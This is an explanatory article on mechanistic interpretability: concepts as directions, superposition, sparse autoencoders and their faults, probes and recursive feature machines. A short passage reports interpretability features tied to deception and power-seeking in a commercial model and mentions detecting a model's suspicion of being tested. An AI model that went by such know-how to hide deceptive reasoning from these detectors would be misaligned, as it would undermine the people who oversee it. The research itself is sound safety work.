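# Automated discovery and interpretation of concepts inside trained language models

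## What a concept inside a language model is

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text. To make a prediction from its input, the network computes long lists of numbers, and no programmer has assigned a meaning to any of them. Researchers who study concepts inside language models look for patterns in these numbers that represent ideas a person can name, such as a city, a language or the suspicion of being tested. This research is part of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a trained network arrives at its output. Much of the work is now automated, with programs searching for the patterns and language models writing short descriptions of them.

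### Tokens, layers and activations

Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, the model looks up a vector, an ordered list of numbers. This starting vector is the same wherever the token occurs. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, compare it to a definition without context, which is enough to predict that "pie" may follow "apple" but not to distinguish a riverbank from a bank that lends money.

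The layers of the model supply the context. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes each token position as having a residual stream, a running vector that every layer reads from and adds to. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 96 layers. Each layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part, usually called the MLP (multi-layer perceptron). Attention moves information between positions. If "water", "mud" and "fish" come before "bank" in a sentence, attention can add information to the stream at "bank" that marks it as a riverbank. The MLP works on one position at a time and consists of hidden units called neurons. A neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream, passes the sum through a function that suppresses low values, and adds its own fixed vector to the stream in proportion to the result. After the last layer,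 the model compares the stream with a stored vector for every token in its vocabulary and turns the resulting scores into probabilities for the next token.

An activation is the list of numbers the model holds at one layer and one position. In the residual stream, this list has hundreds of entries in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has entries.

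Single entries of the residual stream have no special standing, because one could rotate the whole space, rotate the weights to match, and have the same model with different numbers in it. Neurons do have special standing, because the activation function acts on each one separately. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) reserves the word "neuron" for units that the architecture singles out in this way. A researcher can therefore ask what a single neuron responds to, but has to look for directions in the residual stream.

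### Reading a concept as a direction

A direction is a fixed vector in the space of activations, and how far an activation points along it measures how strongly something is present. Suppose a model's activations have only three numbers each, and two texts about cats and two other texts produce the activations below.

| Text | Activation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Cat text 1 | (4, 1, 2) | 11 |
| Cat text 2 | (2, 1, 4) | 11 |
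| Other text 1 | (1, 1, 2) | 5 |
| Other text 2 | (1, 3, 0) | −1 |
| New text | (3, 0, 1) | 8 |

The cat texts average (3, 1, 3) and the others (1, 2, 1). Subtracting the second average from the first gives (2, −1, 2), the candidate "cat" direction. An activation's score is its dot product with this direction, calculated by multiplying the two entry by entry and adding up the products. The new text scores 3×2 + 0×(−1) + 1×2 = 8. The cat texts score 11 on average and the others 2, so a cut-off halfway between, at 6.5, classifies the new text as a cat text.

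We can also use the same vector to change an activation. Adding it to the activation for the second of the other texts gives (3, 2, 2), which raises the score from −1 to 8. Adding a vector in this way while the model runs is called steering. Finding out whether the model then writes about cats requires an experiment.

What (2, −1, 2) measures depends on the texts chosen for the contrast. If both other texts are about tax law, it may well measure "animal" or "household" and have little to do with cats in particular. For contrasts such as male and female or English and French, a researcher can build matched pairs that differ in one respect. But Park, Choe and colleagues (2025) observe in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* that many concepts, such as whether a text is about an animal, have no natural opposite to subtract.

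### Concepts, features and four jobs

The word "concept" here means an idea that a person can name. A "feature" is whatever unit a method returns, such as a neuron, a direction or an entry in a learned dictionary. The vector (2, −1, 2) is a feature, and "cat" is a concept that it may or may not match. The literature uses "feature" more loosely. Elhage, Hume and colleagues considered three working definitions without committing to any, and Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) note in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that some researchers now call a dictionary entry a "latent" because "feature" has too many meanings. A feature need not match any human concept, because training rewards whatever distinctions help to predict the next token, and some of those have no name in any language.

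Work on features involves four separate jobs: finding a feature, describing it, testing whether it influences the output, and changing it for a purpose. Sharkey and colleagues divide reverse engineering similarly, into decomposition, description and validation. They contrast reverse engineering with the approach that starts from a list of concepts and looks for the parts of the network that match.

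A well-known feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 model from the company Anthropic, went through all four. Anthropic's researchers found it with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns a large dictionary of directions. The feature became active on pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge and on mentions of it in several languages. The descriptions "bridge" and "famous landmark" would also have fitted those cases, so the researchers checked that the strongest activations occurred only for that bridge, as Beckmann and Queloz recount. To test the feature's influence, they amplified it, and the model began to bring up the bridge in reply to unrelated questions, including one about the most calorific food at McDonald's. Anthropic then let the public talk to the altered model for a while, using the change for its own sake rather than as a test.

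A feature can pass one of these checks and fail another. For example, a description may fit every text that activates a feature even though the feature has no effect on the model's output. A steering vector may also change the output as intended without anyone being able to say what it represents.

### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

The simplest hope was that every neuron would match one concept, but some neurons respond to several unrelated things and are called polysemantic. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) found many neurons that match one concept in InceptionV1, a network that classifies images, but also one that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Images optimised to excite this neuron contain whiskers, furry legs and shiny bonnets, which shows that it responds to cats and cars separately rather than to a subtle feature they share. Polysemantic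 neurons make a computation harder to trace, because a link between two neurons with five meanings each is in effect 25 links.

The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a model stores more concepts than it has neurons by letting their directions overlap. For example, three arrows of length 1, drawn from the centre of a plane 120 degrees apart, can each stand for a feature. When only the first feature is active, at strength 1, the dot products with the three arrows are 1, −½ and −½. A ReLU, a function that sets negative values to zero, removes the two false readings, so two dimensions can hold three features. But when two features are active together at strength 1, each reads ½ instead of 1. Overlap therefore causes little error when features are sparse, meaning rarely active, and more when they often occur together. Overlap also makes units polysemantic. In this example,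 at least one of the plane's two coordinates has to respond to more than one feature.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues showed that training can produce this arrangement. They gave small networks synthetic inputs made of independent features, passed these through a layer with fewer dimensions, and trained the networks to reconstruct the input. In one case, five features had to pass through two dimensions. When the features were usually active, the network represented the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and dropped the rest. As the features became sparser, it represented more of them, in directions that were not all perpendicular. Networks without a ReLU at the output never did this. These are toy models, and the researchers wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". Spaces with thousands of dimensions do have room for far more features, since the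 number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. In a 2026 line of work, researchers dispute that superposition is the reason neurons are hard to interpret.

### The linear representation hypothesis

Both the cat example and the three arrows assume that a concept corresponds to a direction. The general form of this assumption is the linear representation hypothesis. As Sharkey and colleagues define it, a model represents several concepts at once by adding their vectors, and represents the intensity of a concept by the length of its vector. An activation would then be a sum such as 3 × (cat direction) + 1 × (French direction) + …, with most terms at zero. The hypothesis has a weak form, that some concepts work this way, and a strong form, that all do. The strong form has known counterexamples.

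Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) distinguish three meanings of "linear" in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*. The first is that differences such as "queen" minus "king" and "woman" minus "man" are parallel. The second is that a probe, a small classifier trained on activations, can read off the concept with a weighted sum. The third is that adding a vector changes the concept without changing others.

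The model gives a word w a probability proportional to exp(λ·γ(w)), where λ is the model's final activation and γ(w) is the stored output vector of w. The logarithm of the odds of "queen" against "king" is therefore λ·(γ(queen) − γ(king)). If that difference is parallel to γ(woman) − γ(man) and to the difference for every other such pair, a probe can use one direction to predict the choice in all of them. For steering, the added vector must have a positive dot product with the male–female direction and a dot product of zero with the directions of concepts that vary independently, such as English–French. Adding it then raises the odds of "queen" without changing the odds of a French word. The paper reports such directions for a variety of concepts in LLaMA-2, an open model with 7 billion parameters. It also warns that a trained probe picks up correlations in its data. For example, if the French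 texts are mostly about men, a probe for French will partly measure maleness.

They also warn that the dot product can change while the model's predictions stay the same. Training fixes only the output probabilities, so we can stretch the final activations and shrink the output vectors to match without altering any prediction. In the cat example, the activations (3, 0, 1) and (1, 0, 4) score 8 and 10. If we multiply the first entry of every activation by ten, the cat direction becomes (20, −1, 2) and the scores become 602 and 208. The ranking reverses, although the model behaves as before. Park and colleagues propose choosing the geometry in which concepts that can vary independently lie at right angles, and they estimate the required correction from the spread of the output vectors. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) generalises the point by treating the hypothesis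 as a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations count as the same.

The explanations for why training would favour directions are theoretical. One is that layers consist mostly of weighted sums, and a weighted sum can measure how strongly a direction is present in one step. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) reports another argument that next-token prediction, combined with gradient descent, the usual training procedure, pushes representations towards linear form.

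### From single neurons to written descriptions, 2013–2023

Researchers found the arithmetic of "king" and "queen" in 2013 in word vectors, which give each word one fixed list of numbers. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (April 2017), Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever trained an older, recurrent type of network to predict the next character of 82 million Amazon reviews. They then fitted a classifier for positive and negative reviews to the network's 4,096 units, or neurons, with a penalty that favoured using few of them, and noticed that the classifier relied almost entirely on one unit. A threshold on that unit classified 92.30 per cent of a set of film reviews correctly, compared with 92.88 per cent for all the units together. Holding the unit at a positive or negative value while the network wrote reviews changed their tone, but not perfectly. One sample from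 the negative setting opens with "Great little item."

Meanwhile, researchers working on image models were starting with a concept and looking for its direction in the network's activations. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced concept activation vectors. A user collects pictures of a concept, such as stripes, along with random pictures, and trains a linear classifier to separate the network's activations on the two sets. The vector perpendicular to the classifier's boundary is the concept's direction. The method then measures how much the network's score for "zebra" rises when an activation moves slightly in that direction.

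Olah and colleagues reported in 2020 that researchers still disagreed about whether neurons meant anything, and that many suspected apparent object detectors only tracked texture. They assembled seven kinds of evidence that some neurons in InceptionV1 detect curves. For example, they rotated images until one neuron stopped responding and its neighbour became active, and they rebuilt the detector by setting its weights by hand, based on their own account of how it worked.

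That standard of proof takes months of human work, and language models have hundreds of thousands of neurons or more. In May 2023, OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* used GPT-4 to write a short explanation of each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, a model from 2019. It then scored each explanation by how well the neuron's activity could be predicted from the explanation alone. Over 1,000 explanations scored at least 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match, but the vast majority scored poorly. OpenAI judged many of the well-explained neurons not very interesting.

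### Where the views divide

Researchers have since developed five approaches to finding concepts in a model. The first uses an algorithm to learn a large dictionary of features, then looks for concepts among the entries. The second starts with a concept that somebody has already named and searches the activations for it, as in the cat example. The third is based on the view that the concepts a model reasons with are those it is ready to put into words, so researchers interpret an activation by the words it makes more likely. The fourth trains a language model to take an activation as input and describe it in ordinary prose. The fifth returns to the neuron, on the view that single neurons are interpretable after all. An objection to all five is that a model has no fixed list of concepts to find, and that some of what it represents does not lie along straight lines.

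Researchers also disagree about how accurate machine-written descriptions of features are, and about whether a changed output after an edit proves that the model normally uses the edited concept. A separate, more practical dispute is whether such edits can control behaviour reliably. Researchers have not settled how much of the discovery AI agents can do themselves. The most speculative dispute is about personas, the characters that a model represents and writes as, and whether some of these internal concepts should count as agents.

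## The view that concepts are found by learning a dictionary of features

Researchers who hold this view accept the previous section's hypotheses that a concept corresponds to a direction and that a model stores more directions than it has neurons by letting them overlap. If both are right, the activations contain the concepts, but the concepts can't be read from single neurons. An algorithm could still find them by searching for a dictionary, a large set of directions from which it can rebuild any activation by adding a few entries. Researchers inspect the entries afterwards to work out what each one responds to, so they don't have to name any concept in advance.

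Anthropic's researchers first tried a more direct solution, which was to train a language model without superposition. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) explains why this failed. Suppose that four contexts, A, B, C and D, are equally common, that each is always followed by its own distinct token, and that the model has a single on-off neuron. If the neuron is on only for A, the model predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and otherwise splits its probability equally among three tokens, so its average loss is ¾ × ln 3 ≈ 0.82. If the neuron is on for both A and B, the model always splits its probability equally between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron with two meanings, even though no directions overlap. The researchers decided to leave the model unchanged and decompose its activations after training.

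### How a sparse autoencoder works

Their tool was the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained on activations from a language model whose own weights stay fixed. Its encoder turns an activation x into a list of strengths, one for each dictionary entry and most of them zero. This list is the sparse code. Its decoder multiplies each entry's direction by its strength and adds up the results, which gives a reconstruction x̂. If entry i has encoder weights wᵢ, a bias bᵢ and a direction dᵢ, and b is a constant offset, then:

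strength of entry i: fᵢ(x) = ReLU(wᵢ·x + bᵢ)

reconstruction: x̂ = b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + …

Suppose the activation is (5, 2, 2, 2) and the dictionary has eight entries. For simplicity, let b be zero and let each entry's encoder weights equal its direction. A negative bias then sets a threshold that the dot product must exceed.

| Entry | Direction | Dot product | Threshold | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
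| 1 | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | (0, 1, 0, 0) | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | (0, 0, 0, 1) | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 5 | (½, ½, ½, ½) | 5.5 | 1.5 | 4 |
| 6 | (½, ½, −½, −½) | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 7 | (½, −½, ½, −½) | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 8 | (½, −½, −½, ½) | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |

Only entries 1 and 5 are active, and 3 × (1, 0, 0, 0) + 4 × (½, ½, ½, ½) gives back (5, 2, 2, 2). If entry 1 responds to legal text and entry 5 to French, the activation might come from a French contract.

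Accurate reconstruction does not by itself determine which entries to use. Entries 1 to 4 with strengths 5, 2, 2 and 2 would rebuild the activation equally well, as would infinitely many other combinations. The training loss therefore adds a penalty on the strengths, known as an L1 penalty:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁(x) + f₂(x) + …), averaged over all activations

With λ = 0.3, the penalty is 0.3 × 7 = 2.1 for the code with two active entries and 0.3 × 11 = 3.3 for the code with four. Gradient descent adjusts the weights, biases and directions together over billions of activations. The directions need a fixed length, or the penalty has to account for their length. Otherwise training could double the length of every direction and halve every strength, which would halve the penalty and leave the reconstruction unchanged.

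The penalty also makes the strengths slightly too small. Lowering both strengths in the example by 0.1 raises the squared error from 0 to 0.03 but reduces the penalty from 2.10 to 2.04, so the total falls. To avoid this, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues replaced the penalty with a top-k rule in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024). The encoder keeps the k largest strengths and sets the rest to zero, and the loss is the squared error alone. With k = 2, entries 1 and 5 would remain. The rule sets the number of active entries directly, but gives a simple text as many as a complicated one. BatchTopK, a later variant, sets the total number of active entries for a whole batch of activations, so some activations can use more entries than others.

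Because the thresholds are the same for every input, the encoder only approximates the best code. The activation (3, 2, 2, 2) is exactly 1 × entry 1 plus 4 × entry 5, but the encoder above gives entry 5 a strength of 3, so the reconstruction is (2.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5). Slower methods that search for the best code for each activation would avoid this error. Bricken and colleagues chose the weaker encoder partly because a stronger method might find features that the model itself cannot access. An SAE's encoder is built much like an MLP layer, so the model could plausibly detect the features it finds.

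### From one layer to GPT-4

Bricken and colleagues began with a language model that had one layer and 512 MLP neurons. They trained SAEs with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 entries on 8 billion of its activations, and studied one with 4,096 entries most closely. One of its features responded to Arabic script, which made up 0.13 per cent of the training tokens but 81 per cent of the tokens on which the feature was active, and 98 per cent of those on which its activation exceeded 5. The neuron most correlated with this feature responded to a mixture of non-English languages, so anyone inspecting only neurons would have missed the feature. Setting the feature to zero made the model worse at predicting Arabic text.

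One of the researchers also rated 162 features and neurons for interpretability, without knowing which were which. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons. Those scoring above 8 seemed quite interpretable, while a score of 0 meant that the rater could not form a hypothesis.

In May 2024, Anthropic applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a model then in commercial use. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on the residual stream halfway through the model. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token. Of the features sampled from the smallest dictionary, 82 per cent had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in the preceding layers.

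The Golden Gate Bridge feature came from the largest dictionary. It was also weakly active on other San Francisco landmarks and similar bridges. When the researchers amplified it to ten times its highest observed strength, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. That strength is far outside the range in which the model normally operates.

Another feature provides better evidence of an abstract concept. It was active on the misspelt variable "rihgt" in Python, C and Scheme code, but not on the same typo in an English sentence. It also responded to division by zero and to invalid function inputs, so Templeton and colleagues concluded that it represents a broad range of errors in code. Raising the feature's activation made the model predict an error message for correct code. Lowering it made the model predict the output that faulty code would have produced without the bug. The researchers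 also found features related to deception and power-seeking, but cautioned that a model may represent the concept of lying without producing lies.

A month later, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI reported a dictionary of 16 million entries for GPT-4, trained on 40 billion tokens. They also reduced the share of dead entries, which stop being active during training and waste the computation spent on them. About 65 per cent of the entries in Anthropic's largest dictionary were dead. Gao and colleagues lowered this to 7 per cent by giving the encoder the same starting weights as the decoder and adding a loss term that trains dead entries to predict the error left by the live ones. They found that reconstruction error fell predictably as dictionaries grew, although larger language models needed larger dictionaries to reach the same error.

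### Transcoders and shared dictionaries

Since 2024, researchers have changed both what the dictionary reconstructs and how many models or layers it covers. An SAE reconstructs the activation it receives, whereas a transcoder takes the input of an MLP layer and predicts the layer's output, also through a sparse code. Each entry in a transcoder's dictionary has one vector that determines what activates it and another that it adds to the output. Researchers can estimate how strongly an entry in one layer drives an entry in a later layer by taking the dot product of their vectors, without tracing the signal through thousands of polysemantic neurons. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (October 2026) point out in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a critical survey of 138 studies, that a transcoder approximates a computation and an SAE approximates a state. A transcoder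 therefore introduces a different kind of error, since it could match a layer's outputs without calculating them in the same way.

Another change is to train one dictionary on several layers. The residual stream carries much of its content from layer to layer, so separate dictionaries for each layer may list the same feature many times. Training a shared dictionary also takes less compute, but Lamsiyah and colleagues note that researchers do not yet know how much structure it preserves across layers.

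Sharing a dictionary between models is harder, because the same direction means different things in different models. Earlier methods gave each model its own encoder and decoder, and trained them so that one model's code could rebuild the other models' activations. Entry 500 would stand for the same concept in every model, but each model kept its own direction for it. In *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (November 2026), Zhu and Luo learned one common set of directions plus a private set for each model. Across three image models, the two sets together explained about 60 per cent of the variance, while the common set alone explained 54 per cent and the private sets alone 11 per cent. These figures suggest a large overlap between the models, though the training loss rewarded the common set for reconstructing as much as possible. Zhu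 and Luo did not test language models.

### Reconstruction error

Every dictionary leaves part of the activation unexplained. In Claude 3 Sonnet, the reconstructions explained at least 65 per cent of the variance. Researchers can measure how the missing part affects the model's predictions by replacing the activations with their reconstructions while the model runs. In the one-layer model, the dictionary with 4,096 entries preserved 79 per cent of the MLP layer's contribution to prediction, and one with 131,072 entries preserved 94.5 per cent.

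The equivalent score for GPT-4 was 98.2 per cent, but even a poor reconstruction does well on this score, because it is compared with deleting the residual stream altogether, which is extremely damaging. Gao and colleagues therefore worked out how much computation it would take to train a model that predicts as well as GPT-4 does with the reconstruction inserted, and found that it was 10 per cent of the computation used to train GPT-4. By that measure, the reconstruction leaves out much of what makes GPT-4 better than a model trained with far less computation.

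Larger dictionaries reduce reconstruction error, but perhaps not to zero. OpenAI's scaling curves fit much better with a constant term for error that no dictionary size would remove. One possible explanation is unstructured noise in the activations. Even perfect reconstruction would not show that a dictionary had found the model's concepts, because a dictionary with a separate entry for every possible activation would also reconstruct perfectly without explaining anything.

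Researchers can edit a feature without adding this reconstruction error to the model. They add only the change in the reconstruction to the original activation, rather than replacing the activation with the edited reconstruction. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend this because the measured effect would otherwise combine the effects of the edit and the error. The method preserves the part of the activation that the reconstruction misses, but what that part contains remains unknown.

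### Splitting and absorption

Larger dictionaries also divide concepts more finely. In Claude 3 Sonnet, a single "San Francisco" feature in the smallest dictionary corresponded to two features in the middle one and eleven in the largest. This is called feature splitting, and it raises the question of which dictionary has the right features.

Some splits reflect real distinctions. Bricken and colleagues found one feature for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits, in their dictionary of 512 entries, and three in their dictionary of 4,096. One of the three responded mainly to letters and another to digits. This distinction helps with prediction because the tokenizer merges two neighbouring digits into one token, so a single digit suggests that the next character is not a digit. The third feature puzzled the researchers until they decoded the strings and found that it responded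 to base64 that encodes ordinary text, a category they were unlikely to have searched for. Bricken and colleagues suggested that a small dictionary summarises a larger set of true features, in which case choosing the exact size matters less. This assumes that a true set exists, which some researchers dispute.

Absorption is a more serious fault. *Improving Robustness in Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an entry for words starting with S that ends up covering only short words starting with S. The sparsity penalty encourages this. Suppose the word "snake" produces an activation made of two perpendicular parts of length 1, one for "starts with S" and one for "snake". Two separate entries rebuild it with a total strength of 2. A single entry pointing halfway between them rebuilds it equally well with a strength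 of √2 ≈ 1.41. Training therefore favours a "snake" entry that includes the information about the first letter, and the general entry stays at zero on "snake". The general entry still looks convincing in the examples that activate it, but a value of zero no longer means that the concept is absent, so anyone using the entry to detect the concept would have to allow for missed cases.

Nested dictionaries, known as Matryoshka SAEs, reduce absorption but do not eliminate it. A nested dictionary might have to reconstruct the activation from its first 1,000 entries alone, then from its first 4,000, and then from all 16,000. Because the early entries must also work without the later, more specialised ones, they tend to cover every case of a general concept.

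Narayanaswamy and colleagues combined nested dictionaries with a change to the training data. They replaced 30 per cent of the tokens with "..." before running the text through the language model, so that general and specific concepts would occur together less predictably. In Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, the score rose from 90.8 to 94.6 on a scale where 100 means no absorption, with about 20 entries active at a time. Absorption fell in six of the eight settings they tested across two models, but rose slightly in Gemma with 80 or 160 active entries. The method reduces absorption in most settings without removing its cause, because the loss still contains an incentive to merge entries.

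### Missing concepts

A learned dictionary can lack features for concepts that the model knows. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60 per cent of them in their largest dictionary. They also checked chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, and found that a concept's chance of having a feature depended on how often it appeared in the training text. Chemical elements that people often write about almost always had one, while rarely mentioned ones did not. Extrapolating from this pattern, they estimated that a dictionary would need around a billion live features to include a concept mentioned once in a billion tokens, whereas their largest had about 12 million.

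A concept without its own entry may still be present in the reconstruction. For example, entries for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. Researchers can also train specialised dictionaries on text where a rare concept is common, but they then need some idea of what they are looking for, which makes the method less appealing.

Even a dictionary of unlimited size would not give every concept its own entry. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation in Sparse Autoencoders*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) treat a concept as a set of activations and ask which sets the entries can pick out. An entry with a ReLU is active on one side of a flat boundary, so if it is active at two points, it is also active everywhere between them. Suppose activations at 1 and 3 on a line belong to a concept but an activation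 at 2 does not. Any entries that are all active at 1 and 3 are also active at 2, however many there are. Zhang and colleagues conclude that splitting cannot remove every case of polysemanticity, especially when the task is to separate a narrow concept from the rest of a broader one. Their proof covers entries that have to be active together. Two entries could still cover the concept if one were active at 1 and the other at 3, but the concept would then be split across them. The proof does not directly apply to top-k dictionaries, where an entry's activity also depends on the other entries.

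### Recovery, interpretability and usefulness

These faults are harder to judge because nobody knows the true features of a language model. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, therefore made artificial activations from features they chose themselves. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and added up about 20 of them for each activation, with some directions much more common than others, as in real text. They then gave four types of SAE the correct dictionary size and number of active entries. All four explained about 71 per cent of the variance, but three of them, including the nested type, recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features, and the top-k type recovered 43 per cent. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common, which fits the pattern of missing concepts in Claude.

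When every feature was equally common, the top-k SAE recovered 99.9 per cent, while BatchTopK recovered 3 of the 3,200. Recovery therefore depends heavily on the type of SAE and on how the features are distributed. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite another synthetic experiment, in which a top-k SAE's recovery fell from 98.4 to 23.4 per cent when k rose from 20 to 50. In a real model, researchers cannot know which setting is correct. These experiments also assume that activations are sparse sums of directions, so they test the method under conditions its supporters accept.

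Korznikov and colleagues then examined the scores that researchers use to evaluate SAEs on real models. They trained three versions of a dictionary in which part of the network stayed at or near its random starting values. The first froze the directions, the second froze the encoder weights, and the third let the directions move only within about 37 degrees of where they started. The best results came close to those of ordinary SAEs.

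| Score in Gemma-2-2B | Partly random | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Interpretability of entries | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting concepts with a few entries | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing facts | 0.73 | 0.72 |

This is stronger evidence against the scores than against SAEs. Random directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so a dictionary can still learn a good deal even if training can turn each direction by only 37 degrees. But a high score on these tests is weak evidence that a dictionary has found the model's own features.

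As a different control, Bricken and colleagues trained a dictionary in 2023 on a copy of their model with shuffled weights. Most of its interpretable features responded only to single tokens, which suggested that the richer features in the original model came from what it had learned. Lamsiyah and colleagues report that in several later tests, automated scores were similar for trained and randomised models. Inspecting features by hand in 2023 may have revealed a difference that those scores don't reflect, but doing so for millions of features is impractical.

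The October 2026 survey treats recovering true features, describing them correctly, explaining the model's computation and being useful for a task as separate achievements, each needing its own evidence. Good reconstruction does not establish any of them. How useful a dictionary is depends on the task and on the method it is compared with. In a test of controlling which language a model writes in, adding the average difference between activations scored 84.5, while the same calculation using SAE features scored 42.3. The two methods edited different layers, so the dictionary may not account for the whole gap. Simple probes have also outperformed SAEs in several tests of detecting known concepts.

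Lamsiyah and colleagues advise starting with a supervised probe when somebody can already name the concept, and trying a direction taken straight from the activations when the goal is steering. They see a stronger case for a dictionary when researchers do not yet know what they are looking for, or want to ask many questions with one set of features. They have in mind discoveries like the feature that responded to base64-encoded text.

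## The view that one should search for a named concept

Researchers often already know which concept they want to find. A company that wants to detect harmful requests, for example, needs one concept, not a dictionary of millions of features. On this view, researchers should collect texts with the concept and texts without it, and look for the difference in the model's activations.

Adityanarayanan Radhakrishnan, a mathematician at MIT, compares learning a dictionary to catching one species of fish with a big net. "Instead, we're going in with bait for the right species of fish," he says in MIT News' *Exposing biases, moods, personalities, and abstract concepts hidden in large language models*. The bait is a set of labelled examples. UC San Diego's *A New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements* reports that his team needed fewer than 500 examples per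 concept and less than a minute on one graphics processor. The dictionaries for Claude and GPT-4 took far more computation. However, a targeted search finds only the concepts that someone thought to look for.

### Difference of means and logistic probes

The simplest method is the one from the cat example. If a₁, …, aₙ are the activations on texts with the concept and b₁, …, bₘ are those on texts without it, the difference-of-means vector is:

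v = (a₁ + … + aₙ)/n − (b₁ + … + bₘ)/m

A logistic probe instead learns weights w and an offset c that turn an activation x into a probability that the concept is present:

p(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·x + c)))

Training lowers the average of −log p(x) over texts with the concept and −log(1 − p(x)) over the others, usually with a penalty that keeps w short. The learned w is also a direction, but it can differ from v. Suppose activations have two entries and we have two texts of each kind.

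| Text | Activation | Score along (1, 0) | Score along (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the concept | (2, 1) | 2 | 1 |
| With the concept | (6, 5) | 6 | 1 |
| Without it | (1, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| Without it | (5, 5) | 5 | 0 |

The averages are (4, 3) and (3, 3), so the difference of means is (1, 0). No cut-off along that direction separates the two kinds of text. With a weak penalty, a logistic probe finds the direction (1, −1), which separates them perfectly. The second entry has the same average in both groups, but subtracting it from the first cancels variation unrelated to the concept.

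For steering, the difference of means works better here. Adding (1, 0) to the activation (1, 1) gives (2, 1), which is what a text with the concept produces. Adding (1, −1) gives (2, 0), which resembles none of the four. Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregate and conquer*, make the same point about detection and steering. They find it surprising that one direction so often serves both purposes, and consider the reason an open question. For example, a classifier can tell English from Chinese by the characters alone, yet adding the direction that such a classifier had learned could make a model answer in Chinese. However, *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) tested directions as detectors on 11 tasks and found that those learned by fine-tuning were mainly good for steering. *AXBENCH* (2025), a benchmark for such methods, scores detection and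 steering separately.

A probe can also score well without finding anything the model represents, because a classifier with thousands of inputs can memorise many labels. Researchers guard against this with a control task. Suppose a probe identifies nouns with 97 per cent accuracy. The researcher gives each word in the vocabulary a fixed label by coin flip, so that "dog" is always 1 and "river" is always 0, and trains the same kind of probe to predict these labels in new sentences. The labels are random, so the model should not represent them, and a probe that predicts them must have memorised the label of each word. If it reaches 95 per cent, the 97 per cent for nouns is weak evidence that the model represents nouns as a category.

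A control task does not reveal a flaw in the examples, such as French texts that are mostly about men. Researchers test the probe on texts from a different source to catch such flaws.

### Recursive feature machines

Radhakrishnan and colleagues at MIT and UC San Diego use a more elaborate method, the recursive feature machine. It fits a classifier whose boundary need not be flat, then finds the directions the classifier depends on. Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and others described the algorithm in 2024. Beaglehole and colleagues applied it to concepts in language models in 2025, and the team published a larger study in *Science* in February 2026.

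The classifier predicts the label of a new activation from its similarity to each labelled activation. For two activations x and z, the similarity is:

K(x, z) = exp(−d(x, z)/L), where d(x, z) = √((x − z)ᵀM(x − z))

L is a constant, and the matrix M determines how much each direction counts towards the distance d. At the start, M is the identity matrix and d is the ordinary distance. The prediction f is a weighted sum of the similarities, with weights fitted to the labels. The algorithm then calculates the gradient of f at each labelled activation, which shows the direction in which the prediction rises fastest, and how fast. It replaces M with the average of the gradients' outer products:

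M = (1/n) × (∇f(x₁)∇f(x₁)ᵀ + … + ∇f(xₙ)∇f(xₙ)ᵀ)

Suppose two labelled activations have gradients (2, 1) and (2, −1). The new M has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Moving by 1 along the first entry now counts as a distance of √4 = 2, while moving by 1 along the second still counts as 1. The first entry therefore has more influence when the algorithm refits the classifier. After several rounds, the method returns the top eigenvector of M, the direction along which the average squared slope of f is largest. In this example, that is (1, 0).

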